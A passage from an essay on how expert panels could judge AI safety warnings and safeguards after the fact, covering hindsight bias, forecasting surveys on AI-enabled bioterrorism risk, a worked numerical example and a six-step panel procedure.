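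Suppose that AI does give non-experts this ability, governments and companies adopt the whole package, and 2028 passes without an epidemic. Putting 1.25% and 0.4% into the formula for the probability of prevention gives about 0.85%, so the panel could say that the measures almost certainly did not prevent an epidemic that year. If it reported only that probability, it would make a very good policy look useless, even though the measures would have removed about two thirds of the risk and saved at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85% of 100,000).

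The recorded figure would also protect the panel from a bias too small for it to notice. If hindsight multiplied the odds of a year without an epidemic by Fischhoff's average, the estimated risk without safeguards would fall from 1.25% to about 0.64%. If the panel kept 0.4% for the risk with safeguards, the probability of prevention would drop from 0.85% to 0.24%. His multiplier may not apply to such rare events, but a much smaller one would still matter.

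The difference between two medians is not the median of the experts' individual differences, so the panel should use the individual answers if it can get them. The experts may also have read more into the conditions than the researchers intended. For example, they may have assumed that a world in which governments force companies to check orders has already had a bad scare, and so is more dangerous in other ways. Some of the conditions also came true far sooner than most participants expected. Williams and colleagues found that a model had already matched the virologists on the test, which the median participant had not expected until after 2030. This is a reason to doubt the participants' predictions about AI progress, but not necessarily their estimates of what would follow from it.

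A second survey shows how such forecasts change when new evidence arrives. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models as well. 77 forecasters predicted the results before they were available. Their median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

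Three months later, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results, and 65 of them answered again. On the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is probably legitimate learning, because the trial measured something directly relevant to the risk. Since the first answers were recorded, researchers don't have to ask these forecasters whether the result surprised them.

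Parry and colleagues also asked how much the results of a hypothetical trial would change the forecasters' estimates. For example, if five times as many novices succeeded with AI as without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. A panel could similarly ask forecasters to state, before a restricted year begins, how far a quiet year should lower their estimate of the threat and how far an attack should raise it. If they predict a change of one percentage point but later change their estimate by nine, someone should ask them why.

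*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* provides further estimates, forecasting the yearly deaths from epidemics that individual attackers start. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the author's figures and gave similar medians, though all were very uncertain. For most other AI risks, including the Hugging Face breach and the Mythos release, a panel would have to produce its own estimates after the event.

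### One panel worked through

Suppose ten experts estimate how likely a major attack would have been if the hypothetical company had not restricted its model. Five do not know how the year went, and their average estimate is 20%. The other five know that the year was quiet. If this knowledge shifts their answers as much as it shifted those of Fischhoff's students on average, they put the odds of a quiet year without the restriction at 7.84:1 instead of 4:1, which lowers their estimate of the risk to about 11%.

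Only about one point of that nine-point fall is justified, and only when estimating the risk of a similar future case, which falls to 18.9%. The risk based on what people knew at the release date is still 20%.

The real shift may well be smaller. Fischhoff's participants were mostly students reading about 150 words on an unfamiliar subject, while panelists have a long file and their own knowledge. His multipliers were also smaller for outcomes that people had already expected, and the blind members gave a quiet year an 80% chance. On the other hand, the students didn't have to explain to a government why things had turned out as they did, and the panelists do. The table shows what different shifts would do, if an attack would cost $1 billion and the risk with the restriction stays at 5%:

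| Multiplier for the odds of a quiet year | Risk without the restriction | Expected benefit of the restriction | Probability of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 20% | $150 million | 15.8% |
| 1.2 (Fischhoff's smallest) | 17.2% | $122 million | 12.9% |
| 1.42 | 15% | $100 million | 10.5% |
| 1.96 (Fischhoff's average) | 11.3% | $63 million | 6.6% |

The restriction cost $100 million, so a multiplier of 1.42, well below Fischhoff's average, is enough to make a good decision look doubtful. A panel may therefore answer question B wrongly even if its bias is much weaker than the students', provided the decision was fairly close. If the restriction had cost $20 million, none of these shifts would have changed the verdict.

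The informed members may also lower their estimate of the risk with the restriction. If the same multiplier of 1.96 reduced it from 5% to 2.6%, the probability of prevention would be 8.9% instead of 6.6%. The two underestimates partly offset each other, but the result is still only slightly more than half the correct value.

### The procedure in order

A panel on an AI warning or safeguard could combine the methods that the experiments support in six steps.

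1. **Fix the question and the date.** Before choosing members, the government writes down which warning the panel is judging, what counts as the harm, how long the period lasts, and what the company would have done instead. For GPT-2, the date would be the announcement in February 2019 and the alternative would be releasing the full model that day. For the 2024 elections, the government would have to choose between "deepfakes mislead many voters" and "a deepfake changes the result", which are very different claims.

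2. **Freeze the file.** Staff collect every document that a fixed rule covers, such as everything the company's risk team wrote or received in the 60 days before the date, including internal messages. They leave out later summaries and news articles. If the file is so long that staff need AI agents to search it, they should ask for everything on a topic, such as internet access, and not for the causes of an incident.

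3. **Split the panel.** Half of the members see only the file. The other half also learn what happened. For a famous case such as the Hugging Face breach, almost nobody qualified will be unaware of the outcome, so forecasts recorded at the time have to take the place of the blind half. Where there are none, the government can ask experts from a neighboring field or another country who followed the news less closely, and record what they already know.

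4. **Elicit ranges.** Each member works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate for the risk without the safeguard and for the risk with it. They write down two ways in which harm could have come and two in which it could have stayed away, all starting from the facts in the file. They also rate the decision before anyone discusses the outcome. The error that METR's software developers made about their own work is a reason to keep these ranges wide.

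5. **Compare.** The chair puts the answers of the two halves side by side. With ten members, a gap of nine points could easily be chance, so it is not a measurement of bias. It is still a reason to ask the informed members which document in the file supports their lower figure. If they can name one that the blind members overlooked, the blind members may revise their estimate, and the report should give both versions. If the informed members can only point to the quiet year, their figure should not count towards questions A and B.

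6. **Report A, B and C separately.** In the example, the answer to A is that the risk without the restriction was about 20%, with a plausible range from 9% to 39%. The answer to B is that the restriction was a reasonable decision at a cost of $100 million, but a close one, because the expected benefit falls below the cost if the risk was under 15%. The answer to C is that the restriction probably did not prevent an attack that year. The best estimate is 16%, with a range from 0% to 37%.

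A government that wants one sentence for a press release will be tempted to publish only the answer to C, and the public will then take "probably did not prevent an attack" to mean "was not necessary". The panel can make this harder by putting the answers to A and B first and stating the cost at which the decision would have been a mistake. It can also say which numbers came from members who did not know the outcome, so that skeptical readers can see how much the verdict depends on them.
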